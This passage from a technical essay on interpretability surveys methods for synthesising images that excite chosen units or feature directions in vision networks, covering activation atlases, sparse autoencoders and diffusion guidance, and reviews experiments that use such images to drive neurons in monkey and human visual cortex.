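At $(14, 0)$ the weight is $1/14$ for the active unit and $(n+1)/14$ for the silent one. The silent unit counts the same as the active one under the dot product, twice as much at $n = 1$, and five times as much at $n = 4$. With the cosine, the search also pushes down active units outside the group, which the gap penalty does not do. These units have $v_i = 0$, so their weights are negative when they are active. For example, with a third unit outside the group, activations of $(6, 6, 20)$ still have a dot product of 12, but multiplying by the cosine lowers this to about 4.7.

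*Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the 2019 work, uses the fourth power. It also keeps the cosine factor from falling below 0.1, presumably so that the search still has a gradient when the starting image matches the target poorly.

Both the article and the notebook add a correction called whitening, which accounts for units having different ranges and tending to rise together. The notebook measures how the layer's activations vary together over many images and multiplies $v$ by the inverse of the resulting matrix. If the units are unrelated, this divides each weight by the unit's average squared activation. Suppose one unit typically reaches 10 and another typically reaches 1, and we want an image that excites both to those levels, so $v = (10, 1)$. In the dot product the units contribute 100 and 1, so the second hardly affects the result. Whitening changes the weights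 to $(0.1, 1)$, and both units then contribute 1. Carter and colleagues say whitening can improve the images, but they don't fully understand why. Equalising the ranges is probably part of the reason.

### Which directions mean something?

Any list of 512 weights defines a direction, but that direction may not correspond to anything. *Feature Visualization* shows images for some random directions, and a few depict recognisable textures or objects, but its authors chose those examples because they were interpretable. They report two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions as meaningful as single units, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single units interpretable more often. The authors' own experience falls between the two, as random directions often seem interpretable to them, but less often than single units. They also write that they had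 "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

Even if single units do better than random directions, larger groups are worth studying because some units respond to unrelated things. In the same article, varied images generated for one unit in the layer "mixed4e" showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) call such units "poly-semantic" in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

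One possible reason is visual resemblance. Carter and colleagues found a detector that responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Another, known as superposition, is that a network has more things to represent than it has units. For example, a layer with only two units could distinguish cats, boats and cars by giving a cat $(10, 0)$, a boat $(0, 10)$ and a car $(7, 7)$. The first unit then responds to both cats and cars, although they don't look alike, and the second to boats and cars. The direction $(1, 1)$ picks out cars better than either unit does. This arrangement works only if few of these things appear together, since a cat and a boat in the same patch could produce something close to the pattern for a car.

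So it makes sense to choose directions based on how the units behave on real images. The simplest way is principal component analysis, which picks directions one after another, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares the most important principal components of AlexNet, the network on which CaffeNet is based, with its most important units. The components gave a more complete account of the layer's activity, and participants in a user study found them significantly more interpretable. Directions fitted to the data can therefore do better than units, even though random directions tend to do worse.

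### Finding groups by matrix factorisation

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues looked for groups of units that fire together within a single image. They arranged a layer's activations in a table with one row per patch and one column per channel, and split this table $A$ into two smaller ones:

$$A \approx P\,Q.$$

Each row of $Q$ is a group, given as a list of weights on the channels. Each column of $P$ says how strongly one group is present in every patch. Here is an invented example with four patches, three channels and two groups:

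| Patch | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Right ear | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ear against grass | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Group A has weights $(2, 1, 0)$ and group B has weights $(0, 0, 1)$. Adding the groups in the amounts shown gives back the activations exactly. A direction search with $v = (2, 1, 0)$ would then produce a picture of what group A detects, and group A's column of $P$ shows where that occurs in the photograph. Real data never fit exactly, so the method searches for the two tables whose product is closest to the original.

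The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in either table. This suits the network, whose activations can't be negative either. Groups can only add to one another, so the method can't describe an ear as "ear against grass" minus "grass". This makes the description somewhat less efficient, but in their experience the groups were more independent and easier to interpret.

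The groups apply only to the photograph they were computed from, so each new photograph needs its own calculation. Grouping also discards information, so the choice of what to factorise affects what is kept. Factorising the activations prioritises an accurate description of what the layer detected. One could instead factorise the gradients, to learn what would change the network's output, or estimates of how much each activation contributed to the current output. The article demonstrates this on GoogLeNet because its units seem unusually meaningful, and other networks may well be harder to interpret.

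### Activation atlases

Carter and colleagues wanted an overview of a layer across many photographs. They took a million random ImageNet images, recorded the activation vector of one randomly chosen patch from each, and processed the million vectors as follows:

1. An algorithm called UMAP places each vector as a point on a flat map, trying to keep similar vectors close together.
2. A grid divides the map into cells, and the vectors within each cell are averaged.
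3. For each average, a search with the cosine objective produces a small image.

The images together form an activation atlas. In the atlas for the layer "mixed4c", animal heads shade into fur, then into legs and feet, then into bare ground, beaches and water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. Concepts can merge in later layers. Sand and water are separate in "mixed4c", and both support the class "sandbar", but in "mixed5b" a single image combines them.

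The most useful results came from comparing two classes. Carter and colleagues estimated how much each activation contributes to a class by multiplying the activation by the rate at which it raises the class's logit. When they used this to compare "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one image on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic. That image also strongly supported "steam locomotive", so they suspected that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Another comparison suggested that a baseball would count as evidence for "great white shark" over "grey whale".

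They tested these guesses by pasting objects into photographs. Adding a small baseball changed the network's answer from grey whale to great white shark, and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a frying pan to get the answer "wok" worked less well. They then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class, using patches of random noise to control for the effect of covering part of the image. The patches produced the intended class in about two images out of five, or one in two with the best corner and size. Patches designed by optimisation are far more reliable. The team also tested only one model, and says that not every comparison reveals such a weakness. Still, this is better evidence than most preferred images come with, because the team used the images to predict an error that the network then made.

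Averaging is the weak point. If a cell contains $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, its average is $(5, 5)$, which perhaps no real patch produces, and the image then shows a blend that the network never encounters. A clustering method that keeps its averages near real vectors should avoid this, but Carter and colleagues tried several and found the pictures worse and harder to interpret. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) criticises the flat map itself, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two loses a great deal of information. Smooth paths across an atlas, say from one person to a crowd, might not be smooth in the full space. The layout also depends on the algorithm's settings, and an atlas shows only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs. For other combinations, one still has to choose a direction by hand.

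### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that hold for a whole dataset. It is a small auxiliary network that receives a layer's activation vector and tries to rebuild it from a few items in a long list of learned directions:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i \geq 0$ is how strongly the feature is present. There are usually more features than units. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, so the autoencoder learns to use few features for any one input.

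The layer with cats, cars and boats shows why this could help. Suppose the available directions are $(1, 0)$ for cat, $(0, 1)$ for boat, and $(0.71, 0.71)$ for car, each of length 1. The autoencoder could rebuild a car's activations of $(7, 7)$ as 7 of cat plus 7 of boat, with a penalty of 14, or as 9.9 of car, with a penalty of 9.9. The penalty therefore favours the single feature. The autoencoder has to learn the directions during training, and somebody has to choose how many to allow. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this number to a knob for resolution, because a small set of features gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a large set shows subtler properties.

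To visualise a feature, the search maximises $f_i$ in place of a unit's activation. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski do this for one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using an autoencoder that earlier researchers had trained on that layer. The target is the network that removes noise, which complicates matters because the same feature may do different things early and late in the process. The method has three steps:

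1. They run the model on its training set and count how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each of the 1,000 noise levels. They keep up to three peaks and study each separately.
2. They make a starting image by steering, which means adding the feature's direction, scaled up, to the layer's activations while the model generates a picture.
3. They adjust the latent code of that picture by gradient ascent for 100 steps, which takes about a minute. Before each step they can add the amount of noise that the model expects at the chosen level. Penalties keep the code within the range that Stable Diffusion can turn into a normal-looking image.

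For comparison, they applied the same procedure to single channels of the layer. One channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the dataset images that activated it showed dogs, cats and bears. Another gave butterfly-like shapes at the lowest noise level and only noise at its other peaks. The autoencoder's features were much clearer. Feature 10331 gave a human figure at two of its three peaks, and other features gave roses, cables and waterfall foam. Feature 9984 gave coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset images that activated it shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, so the pattern would be easy to miss from those images alone.

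The results are promising, but the comparison is less controlled than it appears. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute any difference between the two versions to the autoencoder, but they tuned each version by eye and ended up with different penalties and different steering strengths (50 and 500). They also attribute the poor channel images to adversarial patterns, since the search drove one channel to 14.3 when its normal range is 3 to 5. But feature 9984 reached 10.6 when its highest normal activation is 3 to 4, so activation above the normal range doesn't distinguish good images from bad ones. The agreement with dataset images is more convincing, but there were no independent raters, and the examples don't show what share of features produce clear images.

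The starting image may also account for some of what the final images show, since both versions collapsed into noise without it. This is a small concern for the human figure, because steering mostly gave plain grey-blue pictures, so the figure must have come largely from the search. The concern is greater for the diagonal feature, because the steered picture already contained strokes.

Matrix factorisation has returned as an alternative to autoencoders, although for language models. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) allow negative numbers in one of the two tables and build each feature from a small number of units that are active together. The later version of the paper, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, reports that adding these features to the activations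 of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 changed the models' behaviour in the intended way more effectively than adding autoencoder features. Shafran and colleagues also found the same combinations of neurons recurring in features with related meanings. It would be interesting to make images for groups found this way in a vision model, to see whether related groups share visible parts.

### Matching a complete feature vector

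A direction fixes the proportions of the activations but not their strength, so the search keeps exaggerating. One can instead specify every activation exactly and minimise the distance to that target:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert F(x) - F^* \rVert^2.$$

$F(x)$ is the list of activations that the image $x$ produces, which this literature calls a feature vector, and $F^*$ is the target list. If the target is $(6, 6)$, activations of $(12, 12)$ score twice as high as the target itself on the dot product, with or without the cosine factor, but their distance from the target is about 8.5. The distance for the lopsided $(14, 0)$ is 10.

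Early versions adjusted pixels directly and struggled to produce realistic images. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, use guidance on Stable Diffusion instead, with the squared distance taking the place of an activation. At each denoising step, the method adds the gradient of this distance to the model's estimate of the noise:

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + w\, g.$$

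The model removes whatever it predicts is noise, so it also removes anything that increases the distance. Here $g$ is the gradient, rescaled to the same length as $\epsilon$ and with extreme values clipped, and $w$ is 4.

One pass through the denoising steps doesn't bring the image close enough, so the method repeats each step, adding noise back each time to return to the same noise level. Because the overall layout forms early, the method runs each of the first five steps 1,000 times and each later one eight times. With 1,000 steps, that comes to nearly 13,000 rounds per image. The method needs no new training and can run on one graphics card with more than 16 gigabytes of memory.

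Shirahama and colleagues tested the method by taking the feature vectors of 200 real photographs, half from ImageNet and half from MS-COCO, and generating an image for each vector. They mainly used vectors from a ResNet-50 classifier and from the image encoder of CLIP, which is a pair of networks trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. From each run they kept the image whose vector came closest to the target vector, even if it wasn't the final image. Three people then scored how well the generated images matched the originals.

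The examples vary in quality. One image is an acceptable match for the bedroom in the photograph, another lacks the rocking chair that was a main object in the original, a third shows a wolf with impossible anatomy, and in a fourth the grey fox is unrecognisable. If the malformed wolf's vector is very close to the real wolf's, the vector barely reflects how the body fits together, but if it is far away, the search failed. Every picture therefore needs to come with the distance between its vector and the target. Shirahama and colleagues found that a rival decoder, trained to turn feature vectors into images, produced plausible pictures whose own vectors were far from the requested ones, which could easily mislead someone trying to learn what a vector encodes.

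Vectors taken from photographs are a fair test because at least one image is certain to match. Shirahama and colleagues also propose using vectors that don't come from photographs, such as one halfway between a picture and its caption in CLIP's shared space, or one on the boundary between two of a classifier's categories. Possibly no image produces such a vector, in which case the search would return the closest image it can find. If that image's vector is still far from the target, the network may never produce that combination of activations, or Stable Diffusion may just be unable to generate the image that would.

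## Do such images control groups of neurons in real brains?

Every search described so far has run on an artificial network, where a computer can read any activation exactly and backpropagation supplies the gradient. Neither is possible in a brain, so researchers record how neurons respond to a set of images, fit a network model to those responses, and run the search on the model. They then show the resulting images to the animal or person and record again. According to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023), such experiments are valuable because they go beyond correlation. They test whether the researcher can change the brain's activity in a particular way.

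The predicted response is the model's output for an image, and the measured response is what the electrodes or the scanner record. Comparing the two is a direct test, because the image may not produce the response the model predicted. For example, the model might predict 200 spikes per second where the electrode records 90. Many images designed for brain regions have only a predicted response.

### One site at a time in area V4

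Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, ran the full test in V4, an area midway through the monkey visual system. They worked with neural sites, the places where electrodes pick up spikes. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) reuses their recordings and describes how they made them:

1. Three macaques viewed 640 greyscale images while electrodes recorded from V4. Each image showed an object, such as a chair or a boat, at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated natural background.
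2. The team built a model of each site from the activations inside AlexNet.
3. They synthesised new images that the models predicted would meet a chosen goal.
4. They showed each image 31 to 51 times, counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared, and averaged the counts.

The first of Bashivan and colleagues' two goals, called "stretch", was to drive one site beyond its usual range. They report that the synthetic images pushed targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. Those levels can only be the responses to the natural-looking images the monkeys saw, so some untested photograph might drive a site just as strongly.

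The second goal was to excite one site while keeping the others' responses low. This is easy if the sites respond to different parts of the visual field, because the image can put a pattern where only the target site will respond to it. It is harder when those parts overlap. Bashivan and colleagues claim unprecedented independent control even then, though they call the method "not yet perfect".

Both goals target a single site. Success at the second shows that an image can affect one site differently from its neighbours, but the study did not test whether one image can raise activity at, say, five chosen sites together without changing it at five others.

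### Raising several chosen sites together

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. In six experiments with three macaques, they recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the same visual pathway. Each experiment took two days. On the first day, a monkey viewed more than 10,000 photographs, and overnight the team fitted a ResNet-50 network to the responses at typically ten recording sites. They then used the model to alter new photographs, and on the second day they recorded the responses to the originals and the altered versions.

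The alterations are small pixel changes, nearly invisible to a person. The network had been trained to resist adversarial examples. The search took about 5,000 steps per image. No single alteration worked for every photograph, even in the model's predictions, so each photograph needed its own.

In one experiment the team targeted single sites in a group of seven. The first site fired 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The third fired 27 to 164 for the originals and averaged 152 for the altered ones. That is a large rise, but the average is still below the site's response to the best original photograph, so raising a site's response to a given photograph does not necessarily mean exceeding its original range.

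For groups, the target is a direction $u$ in activation space, with equal weights on the chosen sites, zeros elsewhere, and length 1. Write $\Delta$ for the list of changes between the original photograph and its altered version, and $n$ for the number of sites. Gaziv and colleagues split the change into a wanted effect and a side effect:

$$\text{wanted} = \Delta \cdot u, \qquad \text{side} = \frac{\lVert \Delta - (\Delta \cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

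The search rewards the wanted effect and heavily penalises any side effect above a small limit. Both effects are measured in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images, after whitening. A site's normal responses span about $4\sigma$ from lowest to highest.

In four experiments with ten target combinations each, the measured wanted effect was typically $2.7\sigma$, and across experiments it averaged 2.6 times the side effect. An invented example helps to show what such a ratio means. Suppose there are ten sites, five of them chosen, and the total rise is always $10\sigma$:

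| What the image does | Wanted effect | Side effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five chosen sites rise by $2\sigma$ | 4.5 | 0 | no side effect |
| Four rise by $2.5\sigma$ | 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Two rise by $5\sigma$ | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| One rises by $10\sigma$ | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The wanted effect alone can't distinguish these cases because it is a plain sum. The ratio can, but an image that raised only two of its five targets would score 2.4, close to the measured average. The average ratio is therefore weak evidence that every chosen site rose. It also doesn't show that most targets stayed flat, because changes in sites outside the group lowered the ratio in the experiments too.

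A further experiment by Gaziv and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They split the MIT logo into eleven columns, each specifying how much the response at each of six neural sites should rise. To produce these rises, they altered photographs of twelve everyday scenes, cropped and timed to imitate a monkey glancing around. When they arranged the measured changes in a grid, the logo was clearly recognisable. However, each column is an average over 96 images, and single images were less precise. In the earlier experiments, averaging over images improved the ratio from 2.6 to 4.9, because the side effects differ between photographs and partly cancel.

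The size of the effect also depends on which sites are targeted. Ten sites give 637 possible combinations of one to five sites, and the model predicted that activity would be far easier to raise in some than in others. In three of the four experiments, the team used the eight combinations with the largest predicted effects and the two with the smallest. They sampled evenly only in the fourth, so $2.7\sigma$ may somewhat overstate the effect for an arbitrary group. The measured effects largely followed the predicted order, which is a good sign for the model.

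An image can raise activity, though imperfectly, at a small chosen group of recording sites in a real brain. But a person can learn very little from these images about what the sites respond to, because the altered photograph still looks like the original. Each site also usually picks up signals from several neurons, so control of individual neurons remains an extrapolation.

### Whole regions of the human brain

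Researchers can rarely put electrodes into people, so the human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes follow neural activity slowly and indirectly. Most studies average the voxels of a region, such as the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. A few very active neurons can raise this average on their own, just as they can raise a plain sum. An image that raises a region's average is therefore weaker evidence of control over a group of neurons than the monkey recordings are.

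Much of this work relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which holds the fMRI responses of eight people to 9,000 to 10,000 photographs each. NeuroGen (2022) combined models fitted to this dataset with the image generator BigGAN-deep. At first, researchers had only predicted the brain's responses to its images. Gu, Jamison and colleagues then scanned six new people for *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023).

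They targeted a face region, a body region and a word region. For each one they used 40 synthetic images with the highest predicted response and 40 with an average predicted response, and chose two matching sets from 72,000 photographs. In all three regions, the "maximal" images produced significantly higher measured responses than the average ones. The best photographs produced about the same response as the maximal synthetic images in the face and body regions, and a higher response in the word region, probably because BigGAN-deep draws things that usually carry text, such as bottles and watches, without readable letters. Synthetic images produced higher responses than photographs in two regions that the team had not targeted directly.

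In a second session, Gu and colleagues fitted a model to each person and made new images to target that person's face region. The region did not respond significantly more to these images than to images made for the group or for other participants. However, three face regions further along the pathway responded more to a person's own synthetic images than to those made for others.

*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023), by Luo, Henderson, Wehbe and Tarr, replaced the older generator with Stable Diffusion. Their method, BrainDiVE, fits a model to each person's existing scans and uses it to guide the diffusion, with an empty text prompt so that only the brain model steers the content. The images are much more realistic, and the team used them to look for differences between parts of the same region. They tested the images by asking people to judge what they showed. These judgements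 can confirm that two sets of images differ in content, but new scans are needed to check whether the images activate the regions they were made for.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, ran new scans and used no generator. Using two hours of film clips, they fitted a linear model that predicts each voxel's response from about 78,000 activations across the layers of Inception V3. They then ran a Fourier search like Zhu and Cangelosi's. Before searching for each of five regions, they subtracted the average weights of all five from that region's weights, so that the search would target what distinguishes it from the others.

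Shinkle and Lescroart report separate results for two people. In both, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant in three regions for the first person but only in the face area for the second. When they made images from the averaged predictions for four people and showed them to four others, three regions responded significantly more to their own images. These results support the idea that the images excite their target regions selectively, and this selectivity seems to carry over between people. But Shinkle and Lescroart compared each region's images only with those made for the other regions, so the results don't show that synthetic images excite a region more than well-chosen photographs would.

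The closest human counterpart to exciting two chosen neurons is in *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025). Its search adjusts an image description used by a diffusion model and generates the picture only at the end, which avoids running the generator at every step. The final picture might lose the predicted effect, so Chen and colleagues check it with a second brain model that is built on a different image network and was not used in the search.

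Chen and colleagues add two regions' average predicted responses to excite both at once, and subtract one from the other to contrast them. The sum doesn't penalise a gap between the two responses, so one region could dominate, as one unit often does in DGN-AM. In the example they show for the early visual area V1 and the face area, both predicted responses rise, and the second model also predicts both increases. But both models learned from the same person's brain data, so they could share some errors. Nobody has yet scanned people viewing these two-region images.

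Researchers can also use existing photographs instead of generating images. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (2025) searches 73,000 photographs for ones that make the predicted average responses of two areas agree or diverge. This avoids doubts about the image generator, but limits the results to photographs in the collection.

The new scans in *NeuroVolve* cover only the amygdala, a region outside the visual system that is better known for its role in emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) had already synthesised images to raise the predicted responses of the amygdala and four of its parts, using an ImageNet-trained generator much like DGN-AM's. Chen and colleagues scanned new participants as they viewed images made for the amygdala, and report measured activation consistent with their predictions.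 This is a demanding test because the model had to work for new people and in a region that isn't primarily visual, but it covers only the average response of one region.

### Noise, model error and correlated neurons

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, so the monkey studies repeat each image about 40 times. This noise also biases the comparison between intended effects and side effects, because random variation at other sites would look like a side effect even if an image changed activity only at the chosen sites. Gaziv and colleagues estimate this contribution and subtract it. Human scans offer fewer repeats, and head movement and the slow blood signal make responses harder to measure.

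Errors in the fitted model are probably more serious, because the search picks the image with the highest predicted response from thousands of candidates, and the model is likely to overestimate the response to that image. The monkey results fit this, as the model predicted larger wanted effects and smaller side effects than the electrodes recorded. Gaziv and colleagues also tried a simulated monkey whose "neurons" were units of the model's own network, so that only the fitted link between network and neurons could be wrong. Even with as much fitting data as the whole of ImageNet, the ratio of wanted to side effects was a fifth of what the model predicted.

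Gu and colleagues found that, in people, the difference between responses to maximal and average images was larger where the model was more accurate. Better models should therefore give better control, but a model that predicts responses to photographs well can still fail on synthetic images, which may look very different from the images it was fitted to. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) provides data for measuring this, with responses to 284 images chosen to be far from natural scenes, including noise, gratings and single words.

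Images can also be optimised using recorded responses directly, without a fitted model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a macaque views a batch of generated images, electrodes record the firing rate of one chosen unit, and an algorithm uses those rates to propose latent codes for the next batch. This avoids model error, but the search can be misled by noise because the monkey sees each image only once, for a tenth of a second. It also targets only one unit. Scoring each image by the weakest response among several recorded units would extend the search to a group, although noise in any one unit could then distort the score. Gu and colleagues think that using responses to each batch to generate the next would be difficult with fMRI.

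Correlations between neurons limit how selectively an image can control them, and better models can't remove that limit. Suppose two sites rise and fall by equal amounts for every image. Any image that raises the first by $3\sigma$ also raises the second by $3\sigma$, so the side effect is as large as the wanted effect. Real sites are rarely correlated this strongly, but many are partly correlated. When Gaziv and colleagues allowed no side effects, the search on the model found no alteration that worked, and they estimated that the best achievable ratio of wanted effect to side effect was below ten to one. They tested about ten sites at a time, whereas the inferior temporal cortex has around ten million neurons, and nobody yet knows how the method would scale.

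## How can a sentence steer the search through a captioning network?

One way to make an image that fits a sentence is to replace the classifier in the search with an image-captioning network. This network gives a probability to any sentence as a description of a given image, and the search looks for an image that makes the chosen sentence probable. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in 2016 with PPGN, the successor to DGN-AM. PPGN treats class labels and sentences the same way, so it is easier to start with a class label.

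### The PPGN sampler

DGN-AM climbs towards a single best image. PPGN aims to draw varied images from everything that fits the condition, with more probable images turning up more often. Write $p(x)$ for how probable an image $x$ is among natural images, and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the condition network gives to label $y$ when it receives $x$. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the two to get the probability of image and label together:

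$$p(x, y) = p(x)\, p(y \mid x).$$

Fixing the label at a chosen class $y_c$ and dividing by that class's overall probability gives the distribution they want to draw from:

$$p(x \mid y = y_c) = \frac{p(x)\, p(y = y_c \mid x)}{p(y = y_c)} \propto p(x)\, p(y = y_c \mid x).$$

An image therefore has to do well on both factors. Suppose a photograph of a pepper gets a "bell pepper" probability of 0.6 and a grid of noise gets 0.99, but the photograph is a billion times more probable as an image. The product of the two factors is about 600 million times larger for the photograph.

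To draw from this distribution, Nguyen and colleagues use a variant of the Langevin algorithm, which repeatedly moves an image slightly in the direction that raises its log-probability and then adds random noise. The strict version also compares the new image's probability with the old one's, and sometimes returns to the old image. That requires the value of $p(x)$, which nobody can compute for a photograph, so PPGN keeps every step. This is nearly correct for small steps, because the strict version would accept almost all of them.

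The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each step splits into two gradients. The denominator $p(y = y_c)$ is the same for every image and drops out. With a separate step size for each part, and $\nabla$ for the gradient with respect to the image, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y = y_c \mid x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

- The $\epsilon_1$ term is the prior. It moves towards an image that looks more natural, whatever the image shows.
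- The $\epsilon_2$ term is the condition. It raises the class's log-probability, the log-softmax objective from the discussion of paired units.
- The last term is random noise with standard deviation $\epsilon_3$, which should help the search to reach different images.

(The 2019 survey and the DGN-AM update rule given earlier swap $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$.) Setting the three values to $(0, 1, 0)$ gives the unconstrained search that produces fooling images.

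### Estimating the prior with a denoiser

The sampler needs the gradient of $\log p(x)$, and a denoising autoencoder can estimate it. This is a network that receives a photograph with added noise and learns to return the clean version. To remove the noise, it has to move the image towards places where clean photographs are more common, which is also the direction of the gradient. As Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove, an ideal denoiser $R$ satisfies

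$$\frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and the approximation becomes exact as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose the data are single numbers instead of images. The clean values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and training adds noise with variance 0.1. The best guess at the clean value behind a noisy 2 is $2/1.1$, or about 1.82. The formula gives $(1.82 - 2)/0.1 = -1.8$, whereas the true gradient at 2 is −2. With a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate improves to −1.98. The negative sign shows that clean values become more common towards 0, and the denoiser provides this direction without ever computing $p(x)$.

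Nguyen and colleagues first trained a denoiser on pixels. The images became blurry and hardly changed in hundreds of steps, so they moved the search to the generator's latent code $h$. The update became

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \big( R_h(h_t) - h_t \big) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y = y_c \mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2),$$

with $\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\epsilon_1$. A seven-layer denoiser for codes made successive images differ more, but their quality was about the same as DGN-AM's. The researchers suspected that this denoiser modelled the codes poorly. They got better results by letting the generator turn the code into an image and the encoder turn that image back into a code, so that $R_h(h) = E(G(h))$. If a code is unrealistic, the generator tends to draw something more realistic anyway, and the encoder's description of that picture is a better code.

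The version with the best images departs from the theory in two ways. The team trained it without noise, so Alain and Bengio's theorem doesn't strictly apply, though the loop did remove a good deal of noise in tests. They also set the three values to $10^{-5}$, 1 and $10^{-17}$. Typical code entries are around 10, so noise of $10^{-17}$ is negligible, and the method is close to an ordinary uphill search with a learned prior. Larger noise mostly made the images worse without making the search explore faster. The added diversity therefore seems to come from the prior, which keeps moving the code away from the one composition that the classifier scores highest. The search stayed with one composition when the team set $\epsilon_1$ to zero, as in DGN-AM, and drifted among generic images unrelated to the class when they set it too high.

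For class labels, Nguyen and colleagues measured quality with Inception accuracy, the share of images that Google's Inception classifier assigns to the intended class. PPGN reached 59.6%, compared with 76.1% for real ImageNet photographs. AC-GAN, an earlier generator that also takes a class label, reached 10.1% with images half as wide and half as tall, while PPGN's images shrunk to that size reached 54.8%. Inception was not the condition network, so an image that merely fools the condition network would often fail this test. PPGN's images were less varied than real photographs, scoring 0.23 against 0.10 on a measure of similarity between images of the same class.

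### The same two gradients in diffusion models

Classifier guidance, a standard way to steer a diffusion model, adds the same two gradients. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, combine a diffusion model with a classifier as

$$\nabla \log \big( p(x_t)\, p(y \mid x_t) \big) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the partly noisy image at one stage of generation. The diffusion model supplies the first gradient. It has learned to predict the noise in $x_t$, and a network that predicts noise is a denoiser, so its prediction, rescaled and with the sign reversed, estimates the gradient of $\log p(x_t)$. The classifier supplies the second.

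The correspondence with PPGN is closest in the version with random steps. The diffusion model describes the next, slightly cleaner image by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ (how much each value may vary, and together with which others). Guidance moves the mean:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu + s\, \Sigma \, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + N(0, \Sigma).$$

As in PPGN, the mean contains the prior, the middle term is the condition, and the last term is noise. The factor $s$ sets the strength of the condition. PPGN's denoiser stays the same throughout, but a diffusion model denoises at every level from pure noise to a finished picture, so its prior can determine the broad layout first and the details later.

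The two methods also differ in whether they can be used to study an existing network. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on noisy images, because an ordinary classifier is not trained on the half-finished pictures that arise during generation. Images made this way would therefore reveal how that special classifier behaves, rather than how an existing network does. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the target network an estimate of the clean image.

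At $s = 1$, the value in the formula for the product, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of about 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class. At $s = 10$ the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the pictures for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" showed corgis. Multiplying the gradient by $s$ is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$, so going from $s = 1$ to $s = 10$ increases the weight of an image with a probability of 0.9, relative to one with 0.5, from 1.8 to about 357.

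The stronger guidance made the images more realistic but less varied. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.76, while recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. *Generative Models* (2026), a recent textbook, describes the same trade-off. Guidance also still carries some of the risk of producing fooling images. According to *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), one can interpret it as an attempt to confuse the classifier with a gradient-based adversarial attack. A high probability from the guiding classifier is therefore poor evidence that the image is right, as the corgi pictures at $s = 1$ show.

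### From a class label to a caption

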